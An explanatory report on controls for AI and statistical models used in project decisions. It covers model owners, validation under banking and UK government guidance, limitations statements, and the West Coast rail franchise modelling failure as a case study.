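# Controls for AI outputs that shape project decisions: ownership, validation, records and escalation

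## Models that advise on project decisions, and the controls asked for

Organisations that run large projects use computer models to forecast cost and delay, rank competing pieces of work and score the risk that a project will go wrong. A model's output may be a forecast, a ranking, a score or a recommendation. Many outputs are reported without changing anything, but some lead teams to move money, people and dates. As a working definition, an output has material influence when it is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. Lawmakers and bank supervisors have their own tests. Someone may later ask whether anyone checked such an output and who chose to rely on it, and controls are the arrangements that let a team answer those questions.

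### How a project is governed

The UK government's *Project delivery functional standard* (2018), last revised in September 2025, applies to central departments and their arm's length bodies. It contains both requirements and recommendations, which private firms can borrow but are not bound by. The standard defines a project as a unique and temporary undertaking, run in stages, that delivers one or more products or outcomes. A programme co-ordinates a set of projects towards shared objectives.

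One senior person, the sponsor, is accountable for the project's result. UK departments call this person the senior responsible owner. Under the UK government's guide to the role, the owner cannot share or delegate that accountability (two people in a formal job share count as one). The project manager runs the work from day to day and answers to the sponsor. A higher authority, such as an investment board, makes the decisions that exceed the sponsor's limits.

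At an approval gate before each stage, decision makers commit funds to that stage, send the work back, postpone it or end it. They consider whether the organisation still needs the work, whether the business case holds and whether there is enough money to finish. Government projects must also schedule an assurance review before a significant decision, in which reviewers examine the project and report its current state and outlook to the decision makers.

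The project baseline is the approved plan of cost, time and scope that everyone measures progress against. Tolerance is the deviation from the baseline that a manager may handle without asking a higher authority. If the tolerance is four weeks, for example, the manager handles a three-week slip alone but takes a six-week slip to the sponsor.

### Three kinds of model

A forecasting model predicts duration or cost. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari, 2025) presents one that takes in a project's activities, the resources each needs, and the links showing which activities must finish before others can start. The model predicts a duration and cost for each activity, with a range of uncertainty, and combines these into figures for the whole project. Its average error was 23–31% lower than that of the simpler regression and tree-based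 methods it was compared with. The test data were computer-generated networks of 20 to 500 activities and public benchmark sets, so it is unclear how much of that gain would hold on a live building programme. At a gate, such a forecast helps decide what finishing date to promise and how much money to approve or hold in reserve.

A prioritisation model ranks work that competes for the same funds or staff. It takes proposals, along with what the organisation knows of their cost, expected benefit, risk and fit with its strategy, and produces an ordered list, sometimes with suggested staffing. Sanj Bhayro, an executive at the software company Asana, sketched such a workflow in *AI in the Boardroom*, a paper from the Association for Project Management (APM), the UK's chartered body for the profession. In his sketch, software gathers the requirements, ranks the requests and suggests who should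 do them, and a person approves. The list helps decide which projects start and which wait. The ranking is hard to check because a project that ranked too low to start never produces a result to compare with its ranking.

A risk-scoring model estimates how likely a live project is to miss its targets, usually from progress data that the project already files. Moravej, Laroche and Musick (2024), in *Machine Learning Model Prediction of Project Success*, used annual performance data at Canadian Nuclear Laboratories to test whether mid-year information could predict a project's year-end performance. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) oversees the UK government's major projects, which carry a confidence rating of green, amber or red according to how likely they are to deliver on time and on cost. At the end of March 2026, 34 of 189 were red. NISTA uses an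 Early Warning System that draws on existing project data to flag projects at risk of turning red, and its staff are now building the system into reviews (NISTA, 2026). Risk scores help decide which projects get a review or expert help.

### Statistical models and language models

Any of these jobs can go to a statistical model or to a language model, and the choice affects what a team can check.

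A statistical model learns from records of past projects whose outcomes are known. It finds the combinations of features that went with lateness or overspending and applies them to a new case. According to *AI Challenges*, an article on cost and carbon estimating, traditional estimates rest on assumptions and professional judgement and have a structure others can inspect, while trained models rely on statistical relationships in the data. But a statistical model returns a number for a defined event, so anyone with a set of finished projects can count how often it was right.

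A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained on a large body of general text. A manager can give it a project's documents and ask whether the project is likely to run late. The answer will be fluent, but it won't draw on the organisation's own record of late and on-time projects unless the manager supplies that record with the question.

NISTA has both kinds of tool. *Hacking major projects*, by its lead data scientist, Grindlay (2026), lists the machine-learning Early Warning System next to Scout, a tool that helps with assurance reviews. Scout, since renamed Assure Assist, works on text. Review teams spend days on bundles of up to 150 documents, and NISTA's *Supporting assurance reviews for government's infrastructure projects* describes how the tool processes them in minutes and returns prioritised findings with links to the relevant pages. The UK government reports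 that the tool was 92.5% accurate in beta testing at identifying appropriate lines of enquiry. An earlier account from the UK government (2025) reported over 90% accuracy in mimicking human judgement. So the test measured agreement with people about what to ask. It did not measure how often the tool would foresee a late project, and a team that wanted risk scores from it would need a different test.

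A recent test of language models' numerical estimates comes from computing, so it is only an analogy for projects. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026) compared language models' predictions of how long computing jobs would take with those of statistical models trained on past runs. Two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-120B, guessed 99% and 90% too low on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was off by 19% on the same jobs without seeing any examples, and five examples cut its average error in milliseconds by about two-thirds. It had the lowest percentage error of any method on one class of job, but on another its error was more than ten times that of the best trained model. A strong language model can evidently forecast, but its accuracy on one kind of job was a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

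### How widely project teams use them

Surveys show that AI use is rising, but their findings differ on how deep it goes. APM and the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 1,000 project professionals for *AI use in Project Management nearly doubles in just two years* (2025), and 70% said their organisation used AI, up from 36% in 2023. In a further APM survey of 1,000, published in April 2026, 27% considered AI fully embedded in their workflows. APM also reported figures of 25% for forecasting project outcomes, 24% for decision support and 22% for risk forecasting, but did not make clear whether these are percentages of all respondents.

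Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026), in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, describe less extensive use of AI in construction than APM's 2026 survey does. They drew on 1,883 responses to a worldwide survey by the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors in the first quarter of 2026, and averaged five regions with equal weight. About two-thirds of respondents used AI somewhere in their work, but mostly to a limited extent. Early pilots accounted for 39% of respondents, and another 19% used AI regularly in specific processes. Only about 4% reported widespread or full use, whereas 28% of the construction professionals in APM's sample called AI fully embedded.

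Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, since APM asked individuals about their own workflows and the surveyors answered for their organisations. Geography doesn't explain it, because APM's respondents were in the UK, which Storey and colleagues found to be the most cautious region. The lower figures from Storey and colleagues seem the safer guide to routine use, because they set out their questions and weighting in more detail. Neither survey measures how often an output changed a decision.

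### The four controls

Professional bodies and government departments mostly ask for some mix of four things: an owner, validation, a decision record and an escalation threshold.

An owner is a named person who answers for something specific. The model owner answers for the model's fitness, testing and upkeep, and the use owner answers for how a project uses its outputs. The decision owner, often the sponsor on a large matter, has the authority to take the decision and answers for it. In *The New AI Standard*, Walch (2026) writes about the standard of the Project Management Institute, a US professional body, and asks organisations to make clear who is accountable for decisions that AI informs. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) gives teams a workbook for tracking risks and their owners, and recommends that an identifiable "AI governance officer" lead the work. Both are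 guidance and do not legally bind project teams.

Validation means checking, with evidence, that a model performs well enough for a stated use. Here the evidence comes from a control sample of finished projects, with known outcomes, that were not used to build the model. The team runs the model on those projects as though they were still under way and compares its outputs with what happened. A pass can go out of date when the mix of projects changes. In April 2026 NISTA cut its portfolio from 189 projects to about 80, keeping the most complex and strategically significant, so a model trained on the old portfolio would now be used on a different mix.

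"Baseline" means the approved plan to a project manager, but to a data scientist it means a simple method that a model must beat to be worth using, such as assuming that every project will run as late as the average past one. Mirjalili and colleagues use both meanings in the same introduction. A sponsor who reads that "the model beat the baseline" could reasonably think that work had finished early. Using "project baseline" for the plan and "comparison baseline" for the simple method is safer. "Output" can also be misread, because in the UK functional standard it means the product a project makes and hands over, not what a model produces.

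A decision record shows what the model recommended, what the person decided and why. The reason is the most important part. APM's *AI safety in projects* warns that a sign-off with no documented basis for the review will not satisfy the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The duty it describes concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on individuals. For ordinary choices about budgets or review slots, it is a pattern to follow but not an obligation. The record should cover decisions that follow the model's recommendation as well as overrides, which depart from it.

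An escalation threshold is a condition, set in advance, under which an output or a decision goes to a higher authority. Project managers already know one kind, tolerance, which is based on how far a project departs from its plan. A threshold for a model can instead be based on the model's output, for example a very high probability of delay, or on whether the project is unlike any in the training records. Walch asks for such escalation paths where outputs are uncertain or incomplete.

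### An invented example: sixty stations

The running example is a fictional rail company that is upgrading 60 stations as a single programme. Each station is a project with its own manager and baseline. A statistical model trained on earlier upgrades estimates each project's probability of finishing more than three months late. The programme has too few reviewers to examine every station, so the programme office uses these estimates to decide which projects get an assurance review.

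The score never stops work or moves a budget directly, but it has material influence because it affects which stations get reviewed. If the model puts one station at 70% and another at 15%, the first gets reviewers, who may find the trouble while there is time to fix it, and the second is left to its own manager. If the 15% is too low, nobody goes to look at the second station, and if the 70% is too high, the first station's manager loses days to a review that another station needed.

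Even if the programme adopted all four controls, its managers could disagree about which matters most. Some would first test the model on finished stations, and let nobody use its scores to choose reviews until it had performed well. Others would start by naming an owner, because a test result or written record achieves little unless a particular person has to act on it. Still others would have the programme follow the forecast unless someone gives a reason not to, arguing that people who override a good forecast at will tend to do worse than the forecast.

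## The case for testing the model before anyone relies on it

People who would test first treat the model itself as a source of risk. A manager's misjudgment may affect only one station, but a flaw in the model can affect all sixty scores at once, and the bad scores look just like the good ones. The error can also take a long time to notice. A station that scored 15% and got no review may not miss its date for another year, and by then people will probably blame the contractor rather than the model.

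On this view, the other controls depend on testing. Without a test result, an owner has no good grounds for approving or withdrawing the model, and a decision record shows only that somebody relied on the model's score.

### What US bank supervisors ask for

US bank supervisors have worked with this idea since at least April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve called its version SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

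The agencies define model risk as the potential for financial harm from models, including harm from decisions based on their outputs. A sound model with accurate outputs can still be risky if people misuse it. For example, the station model might predict lateness well but cause harm if the finance team used its scores to allocate contingency money, because late stations don't always cost more.

Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts. For conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the data and assumptions behind the model's design and how well the developers' own tests support those choices. Suppose the station model treats a high count of design changes as a warning sign. That made sense in earlier upgrades, when managers logged only major changes. If the company now tells them to log every change, routine changes will raise the count and the model will overstate the danger. A test on finished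 stations would miss this because their records include only major changes.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. In a project, the control sample is used for this comparison. If errors persistently exceed limits the bank has set, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model. The agencies also recommend outcomes analysis for models whose design rests largely on expert judgement, such as a ranking tool whose weights came from a committee.

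Ongoing monitoring continues the checks once the model is in use, because products, clients and markets change. A station programme might hire new contractors or move from suburban sites to city centres. Project outcomes take a long time to appear, so the programme office would also have to watch the inputs, for instance whether managers still fill in progress reports the same way.

The quality of this work depends on who does it. The agencies call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. The analyst who built the station model has the expertise but wants it to succeed. An outside statistician may be independent but know too little about station works to notice that a count of design changes no longer means the same thing. A junior reviewer may find a serious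 flaw that nobody senior acts on.

SR 26-2 also describes an inventory of the models that a bank is using or developing, detailed enough to understand their individual and combined risks. The combined risk is easy to overlook. If the rail company's cost forecast and delay score both draw on the same monthly reports, careless reporting will distort both, and managers may take the agreement between the two as confirmation.

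Models bought from a vendor are harder to check because the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. The agencies still recommend that a bank find out how the vendor designed the model, what data went into it and how well it has performed. Someone inside or outside the bank should validate the model, and the bank should keep comparing the model's outputs with outcomes.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, gives more specific guidance in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. A bank should confirm that a supplier's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, check that the supplier's data are relevant, and monitor the model against the bank's own outcomes. By that standard, a rail company could not rely on a supplier's accuracy figure from road schemes and would have to run the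 product on its own finished stations.

### Using a model before validation is complete

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies accept that a bank with an urgent business need may have to use a model before validating it. In that case, the bank should pay closer attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, tell the people affected about those limitations, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

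Suppose the station programme has to allocate reviews in January and validation will not finish until the end of March. The programme office could reserve three reviews a month for stations that the model flags and choose the rest as it always has. It would tell station managers and reviewers that the scores were not yet validated, and an analyst would compare the scores with the managers' assessments every fortnight. If the model proves worthless, the programme will have misdirected nine reviews.

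UK government analysts have similar latitude. *The AQuA Book* (2025) is the official guide to checking analysis, from the Government Analysis Function, the cross-government body for analysts. It refers analysts with urgent work to separate guidance. A team that has had too little time for proper checks should say so openly in an assurance statement, a short account of what it checked and what limitations remain.

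SR 26-2 sets no deadline for finishing a postponed validation, so a project team should set its own. Otherwise people get used to the scores and the provisional arrangement becomes permanent. The Government Analysis Function suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis or the model. For the station scores that could be 31 March, and the sponsor would have to agree to any extension.

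### What the US guidance leaves out

The three agencies exclude generative AI (which includes language models) and agentic AI (which can take actions on a user's behalf) from SR 26-2 because both are new and changing fast. If the rail company were a bank, its statistical delay model could fall within SR 26-2, but a chatbot asked for the same probability would not. SR 26-2 also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them.

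The agencies still expect a bank to control the excluded tools, using its general risk management to decide which controls they need. In April the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

The OCC has since filled part of the gap. Its framework for bank examiners, published after an executive order of 2 October (OCC, 2026), deals mainly with generative and agentic systems and uses the order's term for AI, "Super Intelligence". Under the framework, controls should depend more on the consequences of failure or misuse than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Project teams could reason the same way. A language model that summarises site reports probably needs less checking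 than a simple formula that decides which stations get reviewed.

SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), non-compliance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to legal violations or unsafe or unsound practices.

Examiners may well ask banks about their models anyway. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

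Telling a project board that US banks must validate every model would overstate the case. SR 26-2 is better used as evidence of what experienced supervisors consider prudent. The agencies based it on supervisory experience and industry feedback, but cite no measurements showing that banks which validate their models make better decisions or lose less money.

### Two British texts, and who has to follow them

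SS1/23 is firmer. The PRA expects firms to meet its principles, assess themselves against them at least once a year and report the findings to their boards. The statement applies to UK banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their required capital. It took effect in May 2024. An April 2026 amendment (PRA, *Appendices to LIAF01/26*) clarified only that the statement's expectations are not conditions for getting that permission.

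In the UK, the PRA expects a firm's validators to have separate reporting lines from the people who develop and own the models, while US supervisors put more weight on the rigour of the review than on who the reviewers report to. A small project team would find the US approach easier to copy, though it would have to judge for itself whether a reviewer was independent enough.

The PRA's principles apply to all models that inform business decisions "regardless of technology", according to its summary page for *SS1/23* (2023). The PRA's definition of a model allows for outputs in words as well as numbers, so it seems to cover a language model that rates a project "high risk". When firms rate a model's complexity, they may need to consider how easily people can explain how it works and whether its data are biased. If a model changes itself in response to new data, the firm should compare its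 outputs from before and after any material change with actual outcomes. A project team that rents a language model has a similar problem whenever the supplier replaces it with a new version.

The Bank of England has not written a separate rulebook for AI. In October 2025, the PRA met 21 firms to discuss how SS1/23 applies to AI and machine learning (PRA, 2025). Breeden and Woods of the Bank told the Chancellor in a letter that most participants in a separate set of AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules.

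The 2025 edition of *The AQuA Book* covers analysis of every kind, including AI. The Government Analysis Function distinguishes verification, which means checking that the work is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it suits its purpose. The station model could pass verification, with every formula correct, and fail validation because it predicts lateness at completion when the programme needs to know which stations are in trouble now. Someone other than the analyst must always do some of the checking, even on quick or simple work.

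The book treats most AI models as black boxes: people cannot readily see or explain how inputs become outputs. It therefore places more weight on the design of the analysis and on experts' checks of the outputs. Analysts should consider testing the finished model on data they did not use to design it. If someone else trained the model, they should devise a suitable test of their own. They should also consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, and decide in advance what would lead them to retrain the model.

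These texts bind an ordinary project team only if its organisation adopts them, as UK government departments largely have. *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025) covers all analysis by or for central government that informs project delivery, whatever the technique. It recommends that teams follow the detailed guidance in *The AQuA Book*, using the word "should". *The AQuA Book* itself defines "should" as comply or explain, so a department's project team that skips the guidance ought to be able to explain why.

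SS1/23 may also cover a project team inside a UK bank, because it applies to models that inform general business and strategic decisions. If the rail company is private, none of the three texts applies to it, but it can adopt any parts it finds useful.

### How to write a limitations statement

The limitations statement is worth borrowing because it takes little time to write and helps people who will never read a validation report. Under GovS 010, the results of an analysis should come with a statement of assumptions, uncertainty and limitations, and comments on how people can use the results. The PRA asks banks to record a model's "operating boundaries", the range of data used to estimate it, and to assume that using the model outside that range carries more risk.

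The statement for a project model should give the model's intended use, the data coverage, the project types missing from the data, the conditions in which the model is known to fail, and the date and version. The example below is for the invented station model.

| Entry | Station delay model |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Helping to choose which stations get an assurance review. Not for setting budgets, judging managers or stopping work. |
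| Project types absent from the data | Underground stations and listed buildings (historic buildings with legal protection). Issue no score for these. |
| Data coverage | 140 upgrades that finished between 2015 and 2024: 100 used to build the model, 40 kept as the control sample. Inputs come from monthly progress reports. No data on contractors' finances. |
| Conditions of known failure | Sites where gas, water or power lines have to move. Of the 12 late stations in the control sample, four scored below 20%, and all four were sites of this kind. Scores are also unstable until a project has filed three monthly reports. |
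| Date and version | Version 2.1, validated 2 November 2026. Do not use after 31 October 2027, or after any change to the progress report form. |

Each entry refers to something the programme office can look up, such as whether a station is underground. A warning that the model "may be less accurate for complex stations" would be useless, because managers would disagree about which stations were complex.

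Four missed stations could be a coincidence. The statement lists them anyway because they have a plausible cause. The utility companies set the timetable for moving their pipes and cables, and the station's progress reports don't record that timetable. A later validation with more finished stations may lead to the entry being removed.

The statement also means the programme office has to choose some stations' reviews without the model. If five of the sixty stations are underground and another seven are listed buildings, those twelve get no score. This is inconvenient, but a score of 15% for an underground station would look as trustworthy as 15% for an ordinary one, even though the model's data included no similar cases.

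The statement should appear wherever the scores do. The Government Analysis Function warns that people are more likely to use a model outside its scope when it has several groups of users. If the finance team receives the station scores in a spreadsheet without the first row of that table, somebody may well use them to set budgets.

### Whether a project can afford the testing

The main objection is that a project may lack the staff and data that a large bank has for validating models. A large bank can pay for a validation department and may have repayment records for many thousands of loans. The US agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A rail programme may have one analyst, who built the model and is the only person who understands it, and a tunnelling programme may have fewer than ten finished tunnels to learn from. Validation also delays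 use of the model, and in the meantime somebody still has to choose the reviews, probably by a method that nobody has tested either.

Supporters of testing reply that rigour should scale with the stakes, and official guidance supports this. The Government Analysis Function sees no need to spend months checking simple analysis that will have little influence on a decision. It asks for more checking when an error would have serious consequences, when the method is new or complex, or when the decision rests heavily on one piece of analysis. The US agencies also tie the rigour of validation to how much a model matters to the business. The OCC has told community banks, which are small and local, that it does not require them to validate their models every year.

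The reviewer can also come from outside the organization. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 changes the model risk playbook*, an article for the financial industry, includes the view that banks can defend using outside or shared validators who have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's developers. *The AQuA Book* suggests that a department without a suitable reviewer find one from another department, a university or a contractor.

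An analyst from another of the company's programmes might spend three days checking the station scores by reading the design notes and rerunning the model on the 40 stations in the control sample. If the company later wanted to use the scores to decide which stations to cancel, three days would not be enough and an outside review would be worth paying for.

This reply deals with the shortage of staff better than the shortage of data. A model used on a first-of-its-kind tunnel under a city needs the most thorough test, but there are the fewest comparable projects to test it on. The sponsor can hire more reviewers, but they will have no more finished tunnels to draw data from. They can still examine the model's design and compare it with other models, though neither check shows how often it is right about tunnels. The Federal Reserve and its partners mention comparison with other models as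 a practical alternative when a model's theory is hard to assess.

The Government Analysis Function has stricter advice for such cases, which is that a team should not tolerate a high risk of consequential error. If more checking can't reduce the risk, the team must consider ending or transferring it. If the team has to accept the risk, whoever commissioned the analysis should fully understand what that means. For the tunnel's sponsor, ending the risk could mean making the decision without the model.

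## The case for a named owner

People who put ownership first start from the premise that somebody has to answer for the decision, whether or not the tunnel's sponsor uses a model. A model can't do that, because nobody can call it before an investment board, discipline it or ask it to put a mistake right. A person therefore has to answer for any decision that rests on a model's output.

They also argue that testing first still requires an owner, because somebody has to order the test, pay for it and act on the result. The invented station model gave scores below 20% to four of the 12 late stations in its control sample, but a person still has to decide whether the programme should use the scores. If nobody is assigned that job, the analysts may assume that the programme office has weighed the result, while the programme office assumes that the analysts would have spoken up.

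A validation also covers only one stated use, whereas an owner can notice when colleagues start relying on the scores for something else. A programme can name an owner on the first day, even if it has too few finished tunnels to test the forecast properly, and that person has to justify relying on it.

### What the professional bodies ask for

The Project Management Institute (PMI) published *The Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Portfolio, Program and Project Management* (2026) in June. PMI says it includes practices for reviewing AI outputs, identifying which ones to escalate, and deciding when to accept or override a recommendation. Pirozzi (2026), a contributor to the standard, writes in *On the First Global Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Project Management* that one section covers accountability, along with data governance, intellectual property and regulation.

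Walch, who works for PMI, argues that people must interpret what an AI system produces and remain accountable for the consequences, partly because AI cannot fully account for an organisation's culture, its stakeholders or long-term trade-offs. That reason could weaken as models improve, but the argument from accountability would still hold, because a board couldn't remove even a much better model from its post.

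Walch also objects that people often check a recommendation only when it looks questionable. She wants organisations to decide in advance where a person must exercise judgement. In the station programme, that could be every monthly choice of reviews. Waiting for a strange score would be a poor rule, because a wrong score of 15% looks the same as a correct one.

In its announcement, PMI (2026) describes the standard as built around "human-in-the-loop oversight at every stage". Such oversight involves a person, but a team still has to work out whether that person is accountable for the model, its use or the decision.

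APM's *Guarding human agency*, a blog post and not a formal policy, takes a similar position in less detail. It says project professionals should define how AI systems ensure fairness and accountability, warns against "automation blindness" (passive acceptance of a system's outputs), and calls for professional bodies to write ethical frameworks. This gives the duty to a whole profession, but a programme office choosing next month's reviews needs to know which of its own people is responsible.

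### Three owners for sixty stations

The model owner, the use owner and the decision owner have different responsibilities, so they sign different things and have different powers to stop. The roles in the station programme might look like this.

| Role | Holder | Signs | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Head of analysis | The limitations statement and the release of each new version | The issue of scores to anyone |
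| Use owner | Head of the programme office | A statement that the scores help to choose reviews and have no other use | Any other use of the scores, or their use in choosing reviews |
| Decision owner | Programme director | Each month's list of stations to review, with reasons | Reliance on a score in that month's choice |

Suppose the company changes its progress report form in March. The limitations statement forbids using the scores after such a change, so the head of analysis stops issuing them until somebody has tested the model on the new form. The head of the programme office goes back to using managers' own assessments to choose reviews. The programme director signs that month's list knowing that no scores went into it.

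In April a senior colleague asks for the old scores to help decide station managers' bonuses. The use owner should be the one to refuse. The head of analysis might never hear of the request, and the programme director has no reason to, because it is unrelated to reviews.

The decision owner can change while the use owner and model owner stay the same. If the company wanted to use the scores to decide whether to cancel a station, the sponsor would probably make that decision. The use owner would first have to agree to the new use, and the model owner would have to say whether the existing tests supported it.

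A small project may not have three people for the three roles. The use owner and decision owner are the easiest to combine, because one person can sensibly decide both how to use the scores and which stations to review, provided somebody else can withdraw the model. Combining the model owner and use owner is riskier, because a head of analysis who has promoted the scores around the company has a reason to play down a bad test result, and there is no separate use owner to ask about it. If the model owner also makes the decision, the same person builds the case for a choice and approves it. In either of the last two arrangements, somebody outside the team should check the model and report to the sponsor.

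A vendor can do much of a model owner's work, such as fixing faults and testing new versions. But the vendor answers to the rail company only as far as the contract requires, and it may know little about stations, so the company still needs an employee as model owner. She can't vouch for code she has never seen, so she signs for how the product performed on the company's own finished stations. Her power to stop its use depends on what the company negotiated. At a minimum, she needs notice of each new version, time to test it and the right to withhold its scores from users if it fails.

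### The West Coast rail franchise

The 2012 competition for Britain's InterCity West Coast rail franchise shows what can happen when nobody clearly holds these roles, although it involved an ordinary financial model, not AI. Sam Laidlaw, who led the inquiry behind the Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), sat on the department's board and had attended a meeting that approved the invitation to bidders. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, is independent of government. It had the same evidence and reached much the same conclusions in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012).

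The department was choosing a private company to run trains between London and Glasgow until 2026. Bidders competed mainly on how much they promised to pay the government. An over-optimistic bidder could take profits in the early years and default later, so the department could require the bidder's parent company to commit money to cover losses, through a subordinated loan facility. A riskier bid needed a larger loan.

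The department had already built a model with 500 economic growth scenarios to test a new scheme for compensating the train company if growth fell short of forecasts. When the department invited bids on 20 January 2012, it had no method for calculating the loans and no time to build one, so officials used the growth model. They arranged no extra checks for the new purpose. Neither investigation could establish exactly when, or at what level, the department decided to reuse the model.

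The model's results were in 2010 prices, but officials thought they already included future inflation. The National Audit Office gives the example of First Group, whose loan was calculated at £252 million but would have been about £355 million after allowing for inflation.

Officials also used inconsistent factors for how strongly passenger demand responds to economic growth, with 1.4 in the model but 1.8 when they adjusted the bids for risk. The inquiry for the Department for Transport found that using 1.8 in the model as well would in some cases have required loans two to three times as large as those the department sought. The department wanted the risk of default to stay at 4.4%, but with the higher factor, the loans it asked for could have left that risk at about 30%.

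On 27 June a committee of senior officials set the final figures. The department had told bidders that it would use the model to size the loans, but the committee applied its own judgement. It reduced the capital required from First Group from £252 million to £190 million, and asked Virgin for £40 million although the calculations showed that Virgin needed no loan. Within days the department's outside lawyers questioned whether it was entitled to do this. According to the National Audit Office, nobody passed the concern to the committee, to the senior body that later endorsed the award, or to ministers.

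The department announced on 15 August that First Group had won. Virgin went to court on 28 August. While the department was preparing its defence, work by the accountants PwC revealed the model error, and the department cancelled the competition on 3 October. By December the department put the cost of staff and advisers at £8.9 million. UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* gives a final direct cost to taxpayers of at least £50 million, most of it compensation to bidders.

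The project had no clear owner from January to March, just as officials began using the model for its new purpose. The role of senior responsible owner was meant to pass from policy staff to delivery staff when the department invited bids, but the National Audit Office found no clear sign that this had happened as planned. A paper of 9 February shows that officials had by then settled on the growth model, and they told the bidders on 24 February.

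Laidlaw reported to the Department for Transport that the analysts who built the model seemed to have thought they were only supplying modelling and didn't have to check whether the results made sense. Three directors general shared responsibility for rail franchising, and none of them led all of it. It was also unclear whether the members of the committee that set the loans decided together or the chair decided. In the terms of the station example, the model had no model owner, and nobody was clearly the use owner. The inquiry held the department responsible for the flawed process, not its outside advisers. A company that buys a model from a vendor should expect to be held responsible in the same way.

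People who would put testing first can also cite this case. Laidlaw found no record of a model audit, and a competent auditor could have found the price error whoever owned the model. Supporters of ownership reply that somebody had to realise that the model's new purpose called for an audit. That seems right about the reuse of the model, but less so about the price error. A rushed timetable, staff cuts and a lack of outside financial advice also contributed, so a named owner alone might not have saved the competition. The inquiry did not take a view on whether another bidder should have won.

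### What the Treasury asked for afterwards

HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommended that each model have a single senior responsible owner throughout its life. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's top official, conducted the review after the two most senior figures in the civil service asked him in October 2012 to examine how departments check their models.

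Any important advice that relies on a model's results should confirm that this owner is satisfied that the checks were appropriate and followed the rules, that users understand the model's risks, limitations and main assumptions, and that the outputs are being used appropriately. To confirm the last point in February 2012, an official would have had to ask whether a model built to test a compensation scheme was suitable for working out the size of a loan.

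Macpherson's owner does the work that the station programme divides between a model owner and a use owner. One owner is simpler and suits a model that serves a single decision. It works less well when several programmes share a model, because the person who maintains it can't easily know how each programme uses the results. In *The AQuA Book*, the Government Analysis Function suggests a steering group for shared models. The senior officer in charge of developing the model would chair it, and each main group of users would send a senior representative.

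Nine years after the review, the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on departments' central registers. But the auditors found six different definitions of "business-critical" in use, and only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register. If departments disagree about which models are business-critical, a rule that every such model must have an owner will apply unevenly.

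*The AQuA Book* names four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it and an approver signs it off. In *Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, a draft chapter of the book, the approver scrutinises the work of both the analyst and the assurer. On quick or simple work, one person may hold several roles, though never both analyst and assurer. Under another draft chapter, *Delivery, communication and sign-off*, the approver should give the analyst evidence of formal approval, such as the notes of the project board that agreed it.

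The approver is the closest of the four roles to a model owner, and the commissioner may be the use owner, the decision owner or both. The match is loose because these roles concern the quality of a piece of analysis, and people may keep using its results long after the approver has signed it off.

The book's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no minimum seniority for any role and leave open whether a committee could hold one. They put more weight on people knowing and accepting their responsibilities. Macpherson's single owner is the safer model here because, although a committee can approve analysis, the officials on the West Coast franchise could not agree on who within the committee made the decision.

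The Australian Government's policy on AI in government requires each use of AI within its scope to have an "accountable use case owner" and an entry in the agency's internal register. The scope includes any use that will materially influence administrative decisions affecting people or organisations. Early experiments are exempt if they carry no risk of harm, add no privacy or security risk and do not commit the agency to anything.

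A general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft Copilot can have dozens of uses. An agency may treat the whole product as one complex use and apply the controls that suit its riskiest part, or it may assess each use separately and appoint an owner for each. The second option is usually better for a project team, because the person who answers for an assistant's meeting notes may not know whether it can forecast delays.

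The Australian policy applies to Australia's government agencies, and Macpherson addressed UK departments and their arm's length bodies, so neither binds a private rail company.

### When the name is only a target for blame

A serious objection to naming an owner is that a company can do so and give her no power over the model. Suppose the head of the programme office signs for the use of the station scores, but a director chose the vendor, the contract lets the vendor change the model without notice, and the programme director expects a list by Friday whatever she thinks of the scores. When a low-scoring station finishes a year late, she is held responsible because she signed, and the people who made the important choices are better protected than they would have been with no owner.

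Fear of blame can also make decisions worse. An owner who expects punishment for any error has a reason to keep quiet about a fault, or to send every high score for review so that nobody can accuse her of ignoring one.

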